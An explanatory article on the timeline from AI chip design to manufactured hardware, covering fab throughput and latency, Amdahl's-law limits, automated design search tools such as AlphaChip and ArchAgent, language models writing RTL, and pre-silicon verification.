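# What sets the time from chip design to manufactured AI hardware, and what could shorten it

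## The steps from chip design to working AI hardware, and how their times add up

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run AI models. Companies such as Nvidia, Google and OpenAI design these chips and send the designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to its customers' designs. The largest foundry is TSMC, in Taiwan. The foundry makes the chips from discs of silicon, called wafers, in a factory called a fab. Packaging plants then join the chips to memory, and server makers build the packages into racks for data centres. The whole process, from the start of design to a running rack, usually takes several years.

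AI models already write some of the design code for chips, search software tries thousands of layouts, and engineers keep proposing new machines for processing wafers. Nearly all of these ideas for getting AI hardware sooner speed up one step. If design or one manufacturing step became much faster, how much sooner would the hardware arrive?

Speeding up one step usually shortens the total time from chip design to working hardware by much less than the advertised speed-up, because the other steps still take as long as before. For a large order, most of the wait comes from the number of wafers a fab can process each week. AI forecasters care how much the total time can shrink because better chips help to build better AI, which may help to design better chips. Negele calls this the compute-compute feedback loop in *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline* (2025).

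### The steps in order

The main milestone is tape-out, when the design team hands over a finished layout for manufacture. For a fast chip on a leading process node (a generation of manufacturing technology, such as "2nm"), the trade site HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* (2026) gives two to three years from concept to tape-out. In an interview for Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* (2026), Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, put the old norm at 18 months to two years, counted from the first design code. The difference between the two ranges leaves roughly six to twelve months for deciding what to build.

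*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), an introduction to chip design from the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists thirteen steps from planning to production. This section groups them slightly differently and continues through to the data centre, which gives twelve steps.

1. Architecture. A team decides what the chip is for, divides it into blocks and sets targets for performance, power and area (PPA, the three measures on which engineers compare designs). Six to twelve months, by the subtraction above.
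2. RTL. Engineers write register-transfer-level code, which describes what the circuits do in each clock cycle. This takes many months, even though most teams write only 20–30% of the code themselves and reuse or license the rest.
3. Verification. Engineers check, by simulation and by mathematical proof, that the design does what its specification demands. The work begins with the first RTL, runs on almost to tape-out, and takes up to 70% of a project's total effort.
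4. Layout. Software that goes by the name of EDA tools (electronic design automation) turns the RTL into logic gates, places them, wires them together and checks the result against the foundry's rules. Usually months, partly alongside late verification.
5. Tape-out. The team sends the layout to the foundry. This is a date and has no length of its own.
6. Masks. The foundry makes the masks, the patterned plates through which, or off which, light projects each layer of the chip onto the wafer. *ZettaLith* (2025), a proposal for a very large AI processor, gives two to three months for a leading node.
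7. Wafers. The fab builds up the chip layer by layer, in thousands of processing steps. Wong and colleagues give three to four months. Fab cycle time is the term for how long a batch spends in the fab from first step to last, waiting included.
8. Packaging. A packaging line cuts the wafer into dies, the individual pieces of silicon, and mounts them. AI chips need advanced packaging, which joins processor dies closely with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Allow about six weeks, testing included; that is the value Ning, Tziantzioulis and Wentzlaff, in *Supply Chain Aware Computer Architecture* (2023), use in their model of the process.
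9. Test. Machines run thousands of electrical patterns through every chip and reject the failures. Manufacturers also run chips hot to catch the ones that would die young, for 72 to 168 hours on average.
10. Bring-up. Engineers power up the first manufactured samples, debug them and measure them. This takes weeks at best. The first version, which engineers label A0, rarely goes into production, and every respin (a repeat of mask making and manufacture with a corrected design) adds months.
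11. Ramp. The foundry goes from samples to volume and works on the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Anything from weeks to years, depending on the size of the order.
12. Racks. Server makers mount the packages on boards and add networking, power and cooling. Assembly is the quick part: GamesBeat's *Welcome to the house that built Vera Rubin* (2026) reports that Nvidia's early racks took hours of hand work and that robots now do it much faster. Validation takes months. Meta's engineers, writing for @Scale (2025), an engineering conference, list seven phases in the life of a new server, three of them rounds of validation.

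Simply adding these durations gives a wrong total, partly because the sources disagree. Wong and colleagues also give eight to twelve weeks from tape-out to first silicon, which is much less than the five months needed for two months of mask making followed by three months in the fab. Priority explains some of the gap, since customers can pay for "hot lots", small batches that the fab moves to the front of the line and finishes several weeks early. The mask estimate may also be high. *ZettaLith* uses it to argue that the proposed chip would need less mask preparation than an ordinary one, and a longer baseline makes that saving look larger.

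The time for the wafer step is better established. Ning and colleagues use 12 to 20 weeks for a batch of about 25 wafers. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites Semiconductor Industry Association figures of about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 for advanced processes. Those figures date from 2021, but the three to four months that Wong and colleagues gave in 2026 fall in the same range.

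The other reason is that the steps overlap. Software teams load the chip's RTL onto emulators, large arrays of reprogrammable chips that imitate the design at around 50 MHz, roughly a thousand times faster than simulating it on an ordinary processor. This lets them start an operating system on the design months before any silicon exists. Rack makers also work ahead. Nvidia had complete Vera Rubin racks running in a lab months before the planned launch. Engineers also have to return to earlier steps. They go back to the RTL when a bug turns up in verification, and may have to go back even further when a signal arrives too late in the layout.

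Chips designed for a new process node also have to wait for the foundry to finish developing it. The foundry describes the node to designers in a process design kit, a set of rules and models that it revises for years during development. Chip design typically starts with version 0.5 of the kit, and production tape-outs use version 1.0. For Intel's 18A node, Wong and colleagues date the engineering release of version 0.5 to March 2023, version 1.0 to July 2024 and the first product to January 2026. A team that finished its design in half the usual time would still have spent much of that period waiting for the node.

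Comparisons of development times therefore depend on where each one starts and ends. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had taken its first chip, Jalapeño, "from design to production in nine months". HotHardware compared those nine months with the usual two to three years from concept to tape-out. But according to Tom's Hardware, the nine months ran from the first RTL to tape-out, and concept to public reveal took just under two years. The fair comparison is with Ho's 18 to 24 months, which makes the saving 9 to 15 months. That is still large, but less than the 15 to 27 months implied by HotHardware's comparison.

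The phrase "new product introduction" also has more than one meaning. Negele uses it for the time from tape-out to mass production of a new chip on an existing process node. Meta uses it for everything before mass production, including the concept stage. Negele's narrower sense is more useful for AI chips because it separates the time that depends on factories from the time that depends on designers.

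### Latency, throughput and cadence

Speed can mean three things. Latency is how long one item takes from start to finish. Throughput is how many items come out per week. Cadence is how often a company releases a new generation.

How long each chip takes (its latency) and how often a company delivers a new one can change independently. Suppose every chip takes 30 months from first RTL to delivery and the company starts a new project each January. After the first 30 months, it can deliver a new chip every year by running enough projects at once, even though each chip still takes two and a half years. The average number of projects in progress equals latency times the rate of starts. Here that is 2.5 years times one project a year, or 2.5 projects, so two or three teams are at work at any moment.

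Nvidia made such a change. TweakTown's *NVIDIA will now release new GPU architecture every year* (2024) recounts that the company brought out new designs about every two years, in 2020, 2022 and 2024, until its chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared a "one-year rhythm". The yearly plan first appeared in a roadmap of October 2023, according to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia*. By 2026 Nvidia was advertising its "annual cadence". A company with a constant latency of 30 months can go from two-year to one-year releases by doubling the average number of projects in progress, from 1.25 to 2.5. This takes more money and engineers, but no step has to get faster, so the yearly releases are not evidence that Nvidia now develops a chip in half the time.

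Similarly, cutting latency doesn't by itself make releases more frequent. If our imaginary company cut its latency from 30 months to 21 but kept starting one project a year, it would still release one chip a year. Each chip developed on the faster schedule would arrive nine months earlier than it would have on the old one. It would also be based on more recent decisions, which helps because the AI models it has to run change quickly.

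OpenAI could shorten the gap too, though it might not want to. Ho doubted that it would run its fast projects back to back, because the underlying technology would not be ready and changing a fleet for a chip 2% better than the last is "not worth it". OpenAI overlaps its projects anyway. By September 2026 its second chip was close to tape-out and its third was in development, Tom's Hardware reported.

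Fabs work the same way on a far larger scale. A fab that finishes 5,000 wafers a week, with each wafer spending 20 weeks inside, has 100,000 wafers in progress at any time. If its machines get a little faster, more wafers may come out each week while each still takes 20 weeks. Wang cites an industry analysis that attributes a 3–5% increase in equipment throughput to AI tools in selected uses, and warns that such a gain need not bring a particular chip's delivery date forward. Speeding up a machine that isn't the bottleneck may not even raise the fab's total output.

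### How the size of the order changes the answer

Ning and colleagues wrote their model after the chip shortage that began in 2020, to let designers estimate how long a chip would take to reach the market under different supply conditions. At the top level it is a sum:

total time = design + tape-out phase + fabrication + packaging

They use "tape-out phase" to mean the work of turning RTL into a checked layout (step 4 above), not the handover itself. They estimate this work by multiplying the number of new transistors by the engineering effort each takes on the chosen node. Only new transistors count, because a team that has laid out one processor core can copy it. In their example, Apple's A11 phone chip, they count about 514 million of the 4.3 billion transistors as new and assume 100 engineers work on the layout. They treat design time as a constant because they found no reliable way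 to predict it from the architecture.

Fabrication has three parts:

fabrication time = queue + (wafers ordered ÷ wafers per week) + fab latency

The queue time is the number of wafers other customers have ahead of you, divided by the same weekly rate. Fab latency is the time one lot needs from start to finish, and in the model it rises from 12 weeks on old nodes to 20 weeks at 5nm. Packaging adds six weeks, plus time that grows with the number and size of the chips.

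If a fab has 20 weeks of latency and no queue, supplies one customer with 5,000 wafers a week, and packaging takes six weeks, an order of 60,000 wafers takes 12 + 20 + 6 = 38 weeks. An order of 600,000 wafers takes 120 + 20 + 6 = 146 weeks, or nearly three years. This customer would receive a bit over a fifth of total 5nm output, which Ning and colleagues estimated at 97,000 wafers a month. At the 70 or so Blackwell processors per wafer that GamesBeat mentions, the smaller order would yield roughly four million processors before losses.

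Now improve the fab in two ways, one at a time.

| | 60,000 wafers | 600,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 38 weeks | 146 weeks |
| Fab latency of 10 weeks instead of 20 | 28 weeks | 136 weeks |
| 10,000 wafers a week instead of 5,000 | 32 weeks | 86 weeks |

Halving the latency saves ten weeks on either order, which is a quarter of the wait for the small one and 7% for the large one. Doubling the capacity saves six weeks on the small order and sixty on the large one. Halving the latency therefore saves more time on orders below 100,000 wafers, and doubling the capacity saves more above that. If there is a queue, doubling the capacity saves even more time, because the fab also finishes the orders ahead sooner.

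These totals cover the time until the last chip of the order comes out. The first chips come out after 26 weeks whether the customer orders 60,000 wafers or ten times as many, and a data centre can start using them as they arrive. For a batch of 25 prototype wafers, the capacity term is under an hour, so nearly all of the wait is latency. A faster fab therefore helps prototypes most, and helps again at every respin.

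Yield enters through the number of wafers. Ning and colleagues use a standard formula for it:

yield = (1 + A × D ÷ 3)⁻³

Here A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. AI processors tend to be close to the largest die that a lithography machine can expose at once, 26 by 33 millimetres. For a die of 8 square centimetres and an assumed 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the formula gives a yield of 49%. The customer then has to order about twice as many wafers as it would if there were no defects, which doubles the middle term of the fabrication time but doesn't change the latency. Real losses are smaller, because designers switch off the broken parts of a chip and sell the rest. Wong and colleagues note that Nvidia's processors almost never have all of their units enabled.

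A package with several kinds of die can't be finished until the slowest die is ready. If the processor die takes 20 weeks and another die in the package takes 24, cutting the processor's fab time to ten weeks doesn't make delivery any earlier.

Ning and colleagues say that their model is for comparing designs, and that nobody outside the industry can verify its absolute values because foundries and design firms keep them secret. They assume no queue unless they state otherwise, so their totals are optimistic when fabs are full. The totals also stop at the packaged chip and leave out bring-up and respins. These limits mostly don't affect the comparison between latency and capacity, which depends only on one term growing with the size of the order while the other stays fixed. In the model, the old 28nm node is the quickest for making ten million copies of the A11, because layout takes less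 effort and wafers get through the fab faster. Makers of AI chips accept slower production on newer nodes because they want the performance.

### When only some steps get faster

Back to the proposals that speed up a single step. The arithmetic is that of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. Wang applies it to hardware projects:

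new time ÷ old time = overhead + the sum, over all stages, of (the stage's share of the old time ÷ its speed-up)

The overhead is any extra work the new method adds, such as reviewing what an AI model wrote, as a fraction of the old total.

Suppose that a chip takes 18 months to reach tape-out and another 12 months after that. Twelve months is a reasonable round number because masks, wafers and packaging take about six and a half to eight and a half months at the durations listed earlier, which leaves three and a half to five and a half for bring-up and the first racks, provided that the first version works. Design then takes 60% of the 30-month total. If design gets twice as fast and nothing else changes, the total falls to 21 months. An overhead of 5% of the original total would add back a month and a half. Even if some future AI designed the chip instantly, the other 12 months would remain,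 so faster design alone can make this project at most two and a half times as fast.

Each time a step is halved, halving it again saves less time. After the first halving, design takes 9 of the 21 months, so halving it again would save 4.5 months. Halving manufacturing time would now save 6 months, although at the start it would have saved less than halving design time.

Wang gives a starker example, in which writing the RTL takes 20% of a project and an AI model does it 20 times faster. The whole project speeds up by a factor of only 1.235, and even infinitely fast writing would raise that only to 1.25. Wang notes that the 20% is made up, and that AI tools which also help with verification and debugging would affect a much larger share of the project. Amdahl's law limits a tool's overall benefit according to the share of the work it speeds up, but better tools might speed up more stages,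 so the law alone doesn't justify dismissing AI in chip design.

The formula assumes that the stages follow one another, but in practice they overlap. The finishing date then depends on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that must be done in order. Writing firmware faster saves no time if the firmware would have been ready before the chip anyway, and neither does finishing the layout faster if the foundry's node is not ready. The formula also leaves out the time saved by overlapping stages. If verification can start on half-finished RTL, the schedule gets shorter although the total work stays the same. Finally, the formula covers only one pass through the steps, so it does not count the time a check can save by preventing a respin.

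Wang also applies three scenarios for 2027 to 2031 (conservative, central and stretch) to three kinds of project. One kind is a custom chip taken as far as a qualified die, meaning a manufactured chip that has passed its characterisation tests. For that chip, the scenarios differ in their speed-ups but all assume a 3% overhead and the same breakdown of time: 15% on specification and RTL, 35% on verification, 20% on layout and physical checks, 20% on fabrication and assembly, and 10% on testing the finished silicon.

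| | Conservative | Central | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and RTL | 2× | 4× | 8× |
| Verification | 1.3× | 2× | 4× |
| Layout and physical checks | 1.05× | 1.25× | 1.75× |
| Fabrication and assembly | 1× | 1.03× | 1.1× |
| Testing the finished silicon | 1.05× | 1.2× | 1.5× |
| Time saved overall | 14% | 32% | 50% |

Wang invented all of these inputs for illustration, and says so. They are not measurements, industry averages or forecasts, and the three columns have no probabilities attached. The table does illustrate why speeding up design work shortens the whole project by less. In the stretch column, RTL is eight times faster and verification four times faster, but the project is only twice as fast, and fabrication and post-silicon testing take up half of the remaining time. For a reusable block of design code, which doesn't need to be manufactured, Wang's stretch case saves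 67% of the time.

The savings also depend on each step's share of the total time, and 30% for everything after tape-out may be low. If that share is 40%, as in the 30-month example, and Wang's proportions still hold within the periods before and after tape-out, the central case saves 28% instead of 32%, and the stretch case saves 45% instead of 50%.

After a die is qualified, production still has to ramp up, and it can take a long time to make enough chips to fill a data centre. If design takes 18 months (78 weeks), and masks and bring-up are left out for simplicity, the earlier order of 60,000 wafers is complete 116 weeks after design starts, and the order of 600,000 after 224 weeks. Halving the design time saves 39 weeks in both cases, so the small customer gets its full order about a third sooner and the large customer about a sixth sooner.

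## Automated search for better chip designs

Design takes up more than half of the 30 months in the example, and software already does part of that work. Most of the newer tools use design-space search, in which they generate many candidate designs, score each one, and use the scores to decide what to try next.

### The search loop and what limits it

In an automated search, a program proposes a candidate, which may be a layout, a set of tool settings or a piece of RTL. Other tools check that it works and estimate its power, performance and area. The program uses these scores to choose the next candidates, building on those that did well, and repeats the process until the engineers are satisfied or the computing budget runs out.

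A well-documented example is *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which searched for better cache replacement policies. A cache is a small, fast memory close to the processor, and the replacement policy determines what to remove when it fills up. ArchAgent runs on AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving computer code. People supply a description of the task, a scoring program and a working policy to start from. In each round, AlphaEvolve puts earlier policies from a database into a prompt and has Google's Gemini models write a changed version in C++. The ChampSim simulator then runs recorded programs on a model processor with the new policy and counts the instructions completed per clock cycle. The new policy and its score go into the database. AlphaEvolve favours high-scoring policies as the next starting points but keeps some variety so that the search doesn't get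 stuck on one idea.

In two days, ArchAgent found a policy that beat the best earlier one by 5.3% on recordings of programs from Google's data centres. On SPEC 2006, an older set of test programs, it needed 18 days to gain 0.9%. Researchers had competed on programs like these for years, leaving little room for improvement, but had explored the Google recordings much less. On those recordings, the policy that had been best on SPEC did worse than the textbook rule of discarding whatever has gone unused the longest. Gupta and colleagues estimate that the search was three to five times faster than human development, based on the earlier designers' own estimates of how long their policies took.

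Scoring the candidate designs was the slow part of the search. A full-length SPEC simulation covers a billion instructions and can take more than 12 hours, and some four-core simulations take two to four days. At 12 hours each, only 36 rounds fit into 18 days if every round has to wait for the previous one to finish. More computers let the search test more candidates per round, but they don't shorten a round, because ChampSim runs on a single processor thread. Gupta and colleagues therefore cut the simulations to at most 100 million instructions so that each finished within an hour, which allows about 430 rounds in the same 18 days.

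The shorter runs were also less accurate. Some gains disappeared in longer simulations, so the researchers had to recheck promising policies at full length. A fault in the simulator also made one early policy seem to win by 3–4%. The policy did not store certain data in the cache, and ChampSim dropped that data instead of sending it on to main memory. On a real chip, the program would have lost its data. ChampSim also gives no circuit area or clock frequency, so people had to judge whether a policy was practical to build. The winning policies are still C++ models for general-purpose processors, and someone would have to turn them into RTL. The follow-up, *ArchAgent v2* (2026), applies the approach to prefetching, which means guessing what data a program will need next.

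### Placing blocks by reinforcement learning

Google's AlphaChip uses a score that takes much less computation. It does one layout task, deciding where the macros go. Macros are large ready-made blocks, mostly memories, and their positions affect how long the wires are and how fast signals arrive. There are far too many possible arrangements to try them all.

The program learns by trial and error, as if placing macros were a game. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, describe how it works:

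- The state is the list of blocks and their connections, together with the positions of the macros already placed.
- An action puts the next macro on the centre of one cell of a grid.
- The reward comes only after the last macro. A conventional program arranges the remaining logic around the macros, and the reward is minus the "proxy cost" of the result.

proxy cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

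Density measures how tightly the circuits are packed, and congestion measures how many wires must run through the same space. On Google's public test circuit, a small processor with 133 macros, AlphaChip's scaled scores were 0.092 for wire length, 0.509 for density and 0.829 for congestion, which combine into a proxy cost of 0.761. After many such games, the program gets better at choosing moves that lead to a low proxy cost. It learns slowly because it gets only one score at the end of each game, from which it must work out which of the 133 moves were good. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) calls this low sample efficiency.

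Researchers have argued about AlphaChip, Google's chip layout method, since its publication. In June 2021 a Google team claimed in *Nature* that the method produced layouts in less than six hours that matched or beat those of human engineers in power, performance and area. The team also reported beating RePlAce, an academic placement program, and simulated annealing, an old method that makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones over time. Google put code online in January 2022, but two important parts were in a form outsiders couldn't read. That same year, a different group at Google reported that properly implemented annealing beat AlphaChip. Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the unreadable parts and reached a similar conclusion in 2023. In 2024 Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, published a critical review that cross-checked both studies.

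Google's team replied in 2024 with an addendum in *Nature*, a trained model that anyone could download, and a paper criticizing the San Diego study. The team objected that Cheng and colleagues had skipped pre-training (practice on other chips before starting on the new one), used too little computing power, perhaps stopped some runs too early, and tested on older process nodes than the 7nm used for Google's chips.

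These were reasonable objections, and Cheng and colleagues reran the study to address them. The new version, from late 2025, uses Google's pre-trained model, test circuits in 7nm technology, and twice the recommended number of training rounds. Annealing produced shorter final wires than AlphaChip in seven of nine combinations of circuit and technology, while AlphaChip had better timing in slightly more than half. On the two larger circuits, human experts beat AlphaChip on the final measurements in five of six cases.

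Their results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor in 45nm technology, also show what is wrong with the proxy cost. "Total lateness" is the total time by which signals miss their deadlines. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Time taken | Proxy cost | Final wire length | Total lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 64 hours | 0.97 | 33 m | 1,490 ns |
| Simulated annealing | 11 hours | 0.88 | 29 m | 3,010 ns |
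| RePlAce | 19 minutes | 1.15 | 27 m | 870 ns |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 20 minutes | 1.02 | 23 m | 360 ns |
| Human experts | under 12 hours | 1.26 | 26 m | 320 ns |

The human placement has the worst proxy cost but the best timing. To check whether this was a fluke, Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 reasonably good placements of a smaller circuit by proxy cost and by final results, then compared the rankings. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement, the match was 0.40 for wire length and 0.09 for total lateness. At 0.09, the placement with the lower proxy cost has the better timing in about 55% of pairs, which is hardly better than chance. Proxy cost may still help to weed out bad placements, which this test left out.

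The San Diego group isn't neutral, since Cheng and Kahng helped write RePlAce, one of the programs that Google claimed to have beaten. But the group has published its data and scripts, while Google has published only some of its own. Google's main counterargument is that it uses AlphaChip. DeepMind said in 2024 that three generations of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, contained AlphaChip layouts, and the *Nature* addendum mentions blocks with over 500 macros. Cheng and colleagues found that on a test circuit with 532 macros, the pre-trained AlphaChip took 189 hours and did slightly worse than ten hours of annealing. They wanted to test the original claim, so they left out a newer option that combines AlphaChip with another placement program. The version Google uses internally may well be better than the one they tested.

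AlphaChip evidently makes layouts good enough to manufacture, but the public evidence doesn't show that they are better than what an ordinary commercial tool produces in 20 minutes. Neither side has measured whether any TPU arrived sooner. The possible time saving looks modest, since experts can place a test circuit in under 12 hours, although real projects repeat placement as the RTL changes. More recent work tries to fix the score used to judge layouts. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* points out that a good placement also depends on factors such as power delivery and the space left around macros, and argues for learning the reward from experts' layouts.

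### Tuning the settings of EDA tools

Synopsys's DSO.ai and Cadence's Cerebrus search over the settings of the layout software without changing the RTL. The software has many options, such as how much area to trade for speed. Twenty options with three choices each give about 3.5 billion combinations. The search program picks a combination, runs the layout software, reads the resulting power, performance and area, and picks another. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, these programs learn from earlier runs, so a new design needs fewer tries.

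The scores here are much more reliable than AlphaChip's proxy cost because they come from the same tools that produce the final layout, but they take much longer to get. In an interview for Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, Markov was most optimistic about AI that manages runs of these tools, for instance by recognising that a run will fail and restarting it. That would reduce the time spent on scoring without making the scores less accurate.

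Chip companies have widely adopted this kind of search. According to the same article, Synopsys has passed 100 production tape-outs with DSO.ai and reports productivity gains of more than three times and power savings of up to 25%. These are a vendor's figures, and the power saving is a best case. Higher productivity also may not save time, since a third of the engineers could take just as long to do the same work. If layout did take a third of the time, and made up 20% of the project as in Wang's hypothetical breakdown, the whole project would take 13% less time.

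### Language models that write RTL

Language models can change the circuits themselves, so they have far more room to improve a chip but can also break it in many more ways. Rewriting an existing block is safer than designing a new one because the old version shows exactly what the new version has to do. In an early case that Google DeepMind reported in 2025, AlphaEvolve removed unneeded bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google adopted the change for an upcoming TPU.

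OpenAI has taken automated search furthest. In November 2026 it claimed PPA improvements of up to 14% on AMD's flagship graphics processor, over versions that engineers had already heavily optimised. Its model rewrote the RTL, then used Synopsys tools to check that each block behaved as before and to measure the change in PPA. AMD has put some of the changes into a design that it recently taped out and is keeping others for later versions. On blocks of AMD's next flagship CPU, the gains were below 10%.

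The 14% figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the gain was in power, performance or area. Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* points out that the improvements apply to individual blocks, so the whole processor won't be 14% faster. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* notes that OpenAI didn't disclose which models it used.

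OpenAI estimates that changes proposed by its models cut the area of the logic cells in its Jalapeño chip by about 13% in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit. One redesigned multiplier took up 15% less area and needed one clock cycle instead of two. The exact figures are uncertain, because Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI had given 8% at the Hot Chips conference for what seems to be the same vector hardware. The manufactured chip contains these changes, and they worked in bring-up, the first tests of a new chip, which most results in this field have not reached.

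OpenAI also compared its models on two small open-source processor cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex. In one task, the models had to change the existing RTL so that the core executed more instructions per second. In the other, they designed a core from scratch to meet written requirements. A design scored zero if it failed a check in simulation or took up more than 16 times the original area. Otherwise, OpenAI measured how many instructions it completed per clock cycle on programs the model hadn't seen, and multiplied that by an estimate of the highest clock frequency. The best result on each core counted as 1.0.

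There were 9,881 scored runs. With about 112,000 tokens of text per run, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average on both cores when it rewrote existing RTL, and all five models scored higher when starting from scratch. OpenAI says part of that difference arises because a model that starts from scratch can leave out features, such as performance counters, that the test programs hardly reward. It also says that a tighter area limit and timing checks after physical synthesis would make the test more like production work. Few companies would accept a core 16 times the size. The scale depends on the best run, so the scores rank the models but don't show how much faster the cores became.

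The system in *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) takes a chip design from specification to layout. Given a 219-word description of a simple processor and access to a reference simulator, it finished several complete versions within 12 hours. It wrote and reviewed a design proposal, wrote and tested each module, and then compared the whole processor's behaviour with the simulator's. When the results differed, it searched the recorded signals for the cause. In one case, the processor was executing instructions that a jump should have skipped. Once the design worked, the system ran the layout tools and changed the RTL wherever signals were late.

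According to the tools, the resulting processor would run at 1.48 GHz, short of the 1.6 GHz target. Krishna and colleagues compare its speed to that of a low-end laptop processor from 2011. They used an academic imitation of a 7nm process, and no one has manufactured the design. Without its caches, the core covers about 2,800 square micrometres, so more than 280,000 of them would fit on an AI processor die of 8 square centimetres. They report that the system sometimes treated RTL as ordinary software, as if fewer lines of code would make a faster circuit. It also sometimes produced a much slower processor when the specification didn't set a measurable limit on clock cycles per instruction.

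Krishna and colleagues, who sell the system through their company Verkor, expect teams using it to tape out the most complex chips in three to six months instead of 18 to 36. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because earlier in the paper 18 to 36 months is the time to bring a chip to market, which includes manufacturing after tape-out. Verkor has since moved on to AI hardware. *CHIA* (2026) cites a follow-up paper in which, according to its title, a chip for running AI models was designed in 80 hours.

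*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes an actual tape-out. One person, directing AI agents in evenings and weekends, went from an empty code repository on 6 July 2026 to a small design on a shared manufacturing run in five weeks. The design is far smaller than an AI chip.

Two human architects wrote the specification for an AI chip called Redwood, and the startup Architect Labs said in August 2026 that its system then produced the RTL, tests and firmware in under two weeks. The company also says that Redwood beats Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for running AI outside data centres. However, Redwood exists only on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reprogram. In *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, Peddie calls it "a prototype and a projection".

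On the FPGA, Redwood was slower than the Jetson. *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, gives 12.1 tokens a second for Redwood at 250 MHz and 28 for the Jetson at 1,020 MHz, both running the same small language model. The claim that Redwood is faster rests on an estimate of 49 tokens a second for a version made on a Samsung 8nm process. *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano* (Buntz, 2026) reports that this version would also use about 47% less power. If speed rises in proportion to clock frequency, 49 tokens a second requires about 1 GHz, four times the frequency on the FPGA.

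Architect Labs' next design, a general-purpose processor called Frostbite, shows how such estimates can go wrong. It reached 800 MHz in early synthesis but only 500 MHz in the final layout, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*. If Redwood's estimate were off by the same proportion, Redwood would manage about 31 tokens a second and barely beat the Jetson. Frostbite's performance per watt was 6.02 times that of an unnamed comparison core on the ten programs used for tuning, but only 3.83 times on the 15 held back until the end. Like Redwood, Frostbite hasn't been manufactured. Architect Labs does seem to have produced a working prototype quickly, but it hasn't yet shown a better chip or a finished one.

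### A better chip or an earlier chip

A design team with a faster tool can tape out as soon as the chip meets its original targets, or it can keep the original date and keep improving the chip until then. Most of the results above are improvements in power, performance and area (PPA), so they don't show that any chip arrived earlier.

OpenAI describes the AMD work as "roughly a year of progress achieved in less than 5 months". The year refers to how much improvement engineers would normally achieve in that time, not to time taken off the schedule. Asianet Newsable's *Why Is AMD Stock Rising Overnight?* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling it an "additional" year of progress. If AMD had needed that much improvement before it could tape out, the models might have saved it seven months, but OpenAI doesn't say that AMD moved any date. Some changes made it into the recent tape-out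 and others have to wait for later versions, which suggests that AMD kept to its schedule and used whatever was ready.

A chip designer answering questions online about machine-learned placement expected design teams to spend any time saved on further work on the chip rather than release it earlier. If verification took 11 months instead of 12, the designer would use the extra month to improve the RTL or run more simulations, though cutting it to six months might be worth paying for. Time saved on layout would also go into the RTL, because chip companies are used to releasing products every year or two, and tools and habits change slowly. The designer allowed that AI chips might be different, but thought the yearly rhythm was already ingrained there too.

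Borivoje Nikolić, a Berkeley professor and one of ArchAgent's developers, also expects engineers to use the time they save to explore designs they wouldn't otherwise have tried. He told Tom's Hardware that, for now, the industry seems more interested in doing the same work more cheaply. Companies racing to build AI hardware have more reason than most to finish sooner instead. OpenAI credits its models with helping Jalapeño reach tape-out in nine months, so it seems to have used them for both purposes.

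A better chip can deliver the computing power of a very large order sooner, because the customer needs fewer wafers. In the earlier example, the fab needs 120 weeks to process 600,000 wafers. If the whole chip did 14% more work, which is a generous assumption, the customer would need 12% fewer wafers and would have the same computing power about 15 weeks sooner. For an order of 60,000 wafers, the same improvement would save only a week and a half. Taping out seven months earlier would save about 30 weeks on either order, so under these assumptions the better chip would be the faster choice only for orders above roughly 1.2 million wafers. A 3% gain for the whole chip is more plausible when only some blocks improve. That would complete the large order three and a half weeks sooner, but the first chips would arrive no earlier.

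## Verification before manufacture and the cost of a faulty first chip

Faster design can get a chip to tape-out sooner, but the chip may not work when it comes back from the fab. Correcting the design and making the chip again, called a respin, takes months, and new masks on an advanced node cost tens of millions of dollars. To avoid that, design teams put more effort into checking a chip than into writing its design. If the checking can't keep up, faster design doesn't bring tape-out forward.

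### What each kind of check can catch

For example, a small queue might hold data on its way from one part of a chip to another. It has four slots, 0 to 3, and three registers, which are a write pointer (where the next item goes), a read pointer (where the next item comes from) and a count of the items waiting. A reset should empty the queue. In the reset code, the designer sets the count and the write pointer to zero but forgets the read pointer.

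Suppose items A, B and C go in, and A and B come out, so the read pointer is at 2. After a reset, D goes into slot 0. The next read takes slot 2 and delivers C, which the reset should have thrown away. The read after that delivers whatever was in slot 3, and from then on every new item comes out two places late. The number of items going in still matches the number coming out, so a test that only counts them would pass.

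Simulation runs the RTL on ordinary computers and compares its outputs with those of a reference model. Engineers set rules for legal inputs, and the tool generates millions of random combinations that follow them. Passing these tests doesn't show that the design handles sequences they didn't run. The faulty queue passes every test if the tests reset it only once, at the start, and the simulator begins with every register at zero. Wang describes a buffer with a similar flaw. It loses data when the receiver suddenly stops accepting it, so a short test without such pauses would miss the problem.

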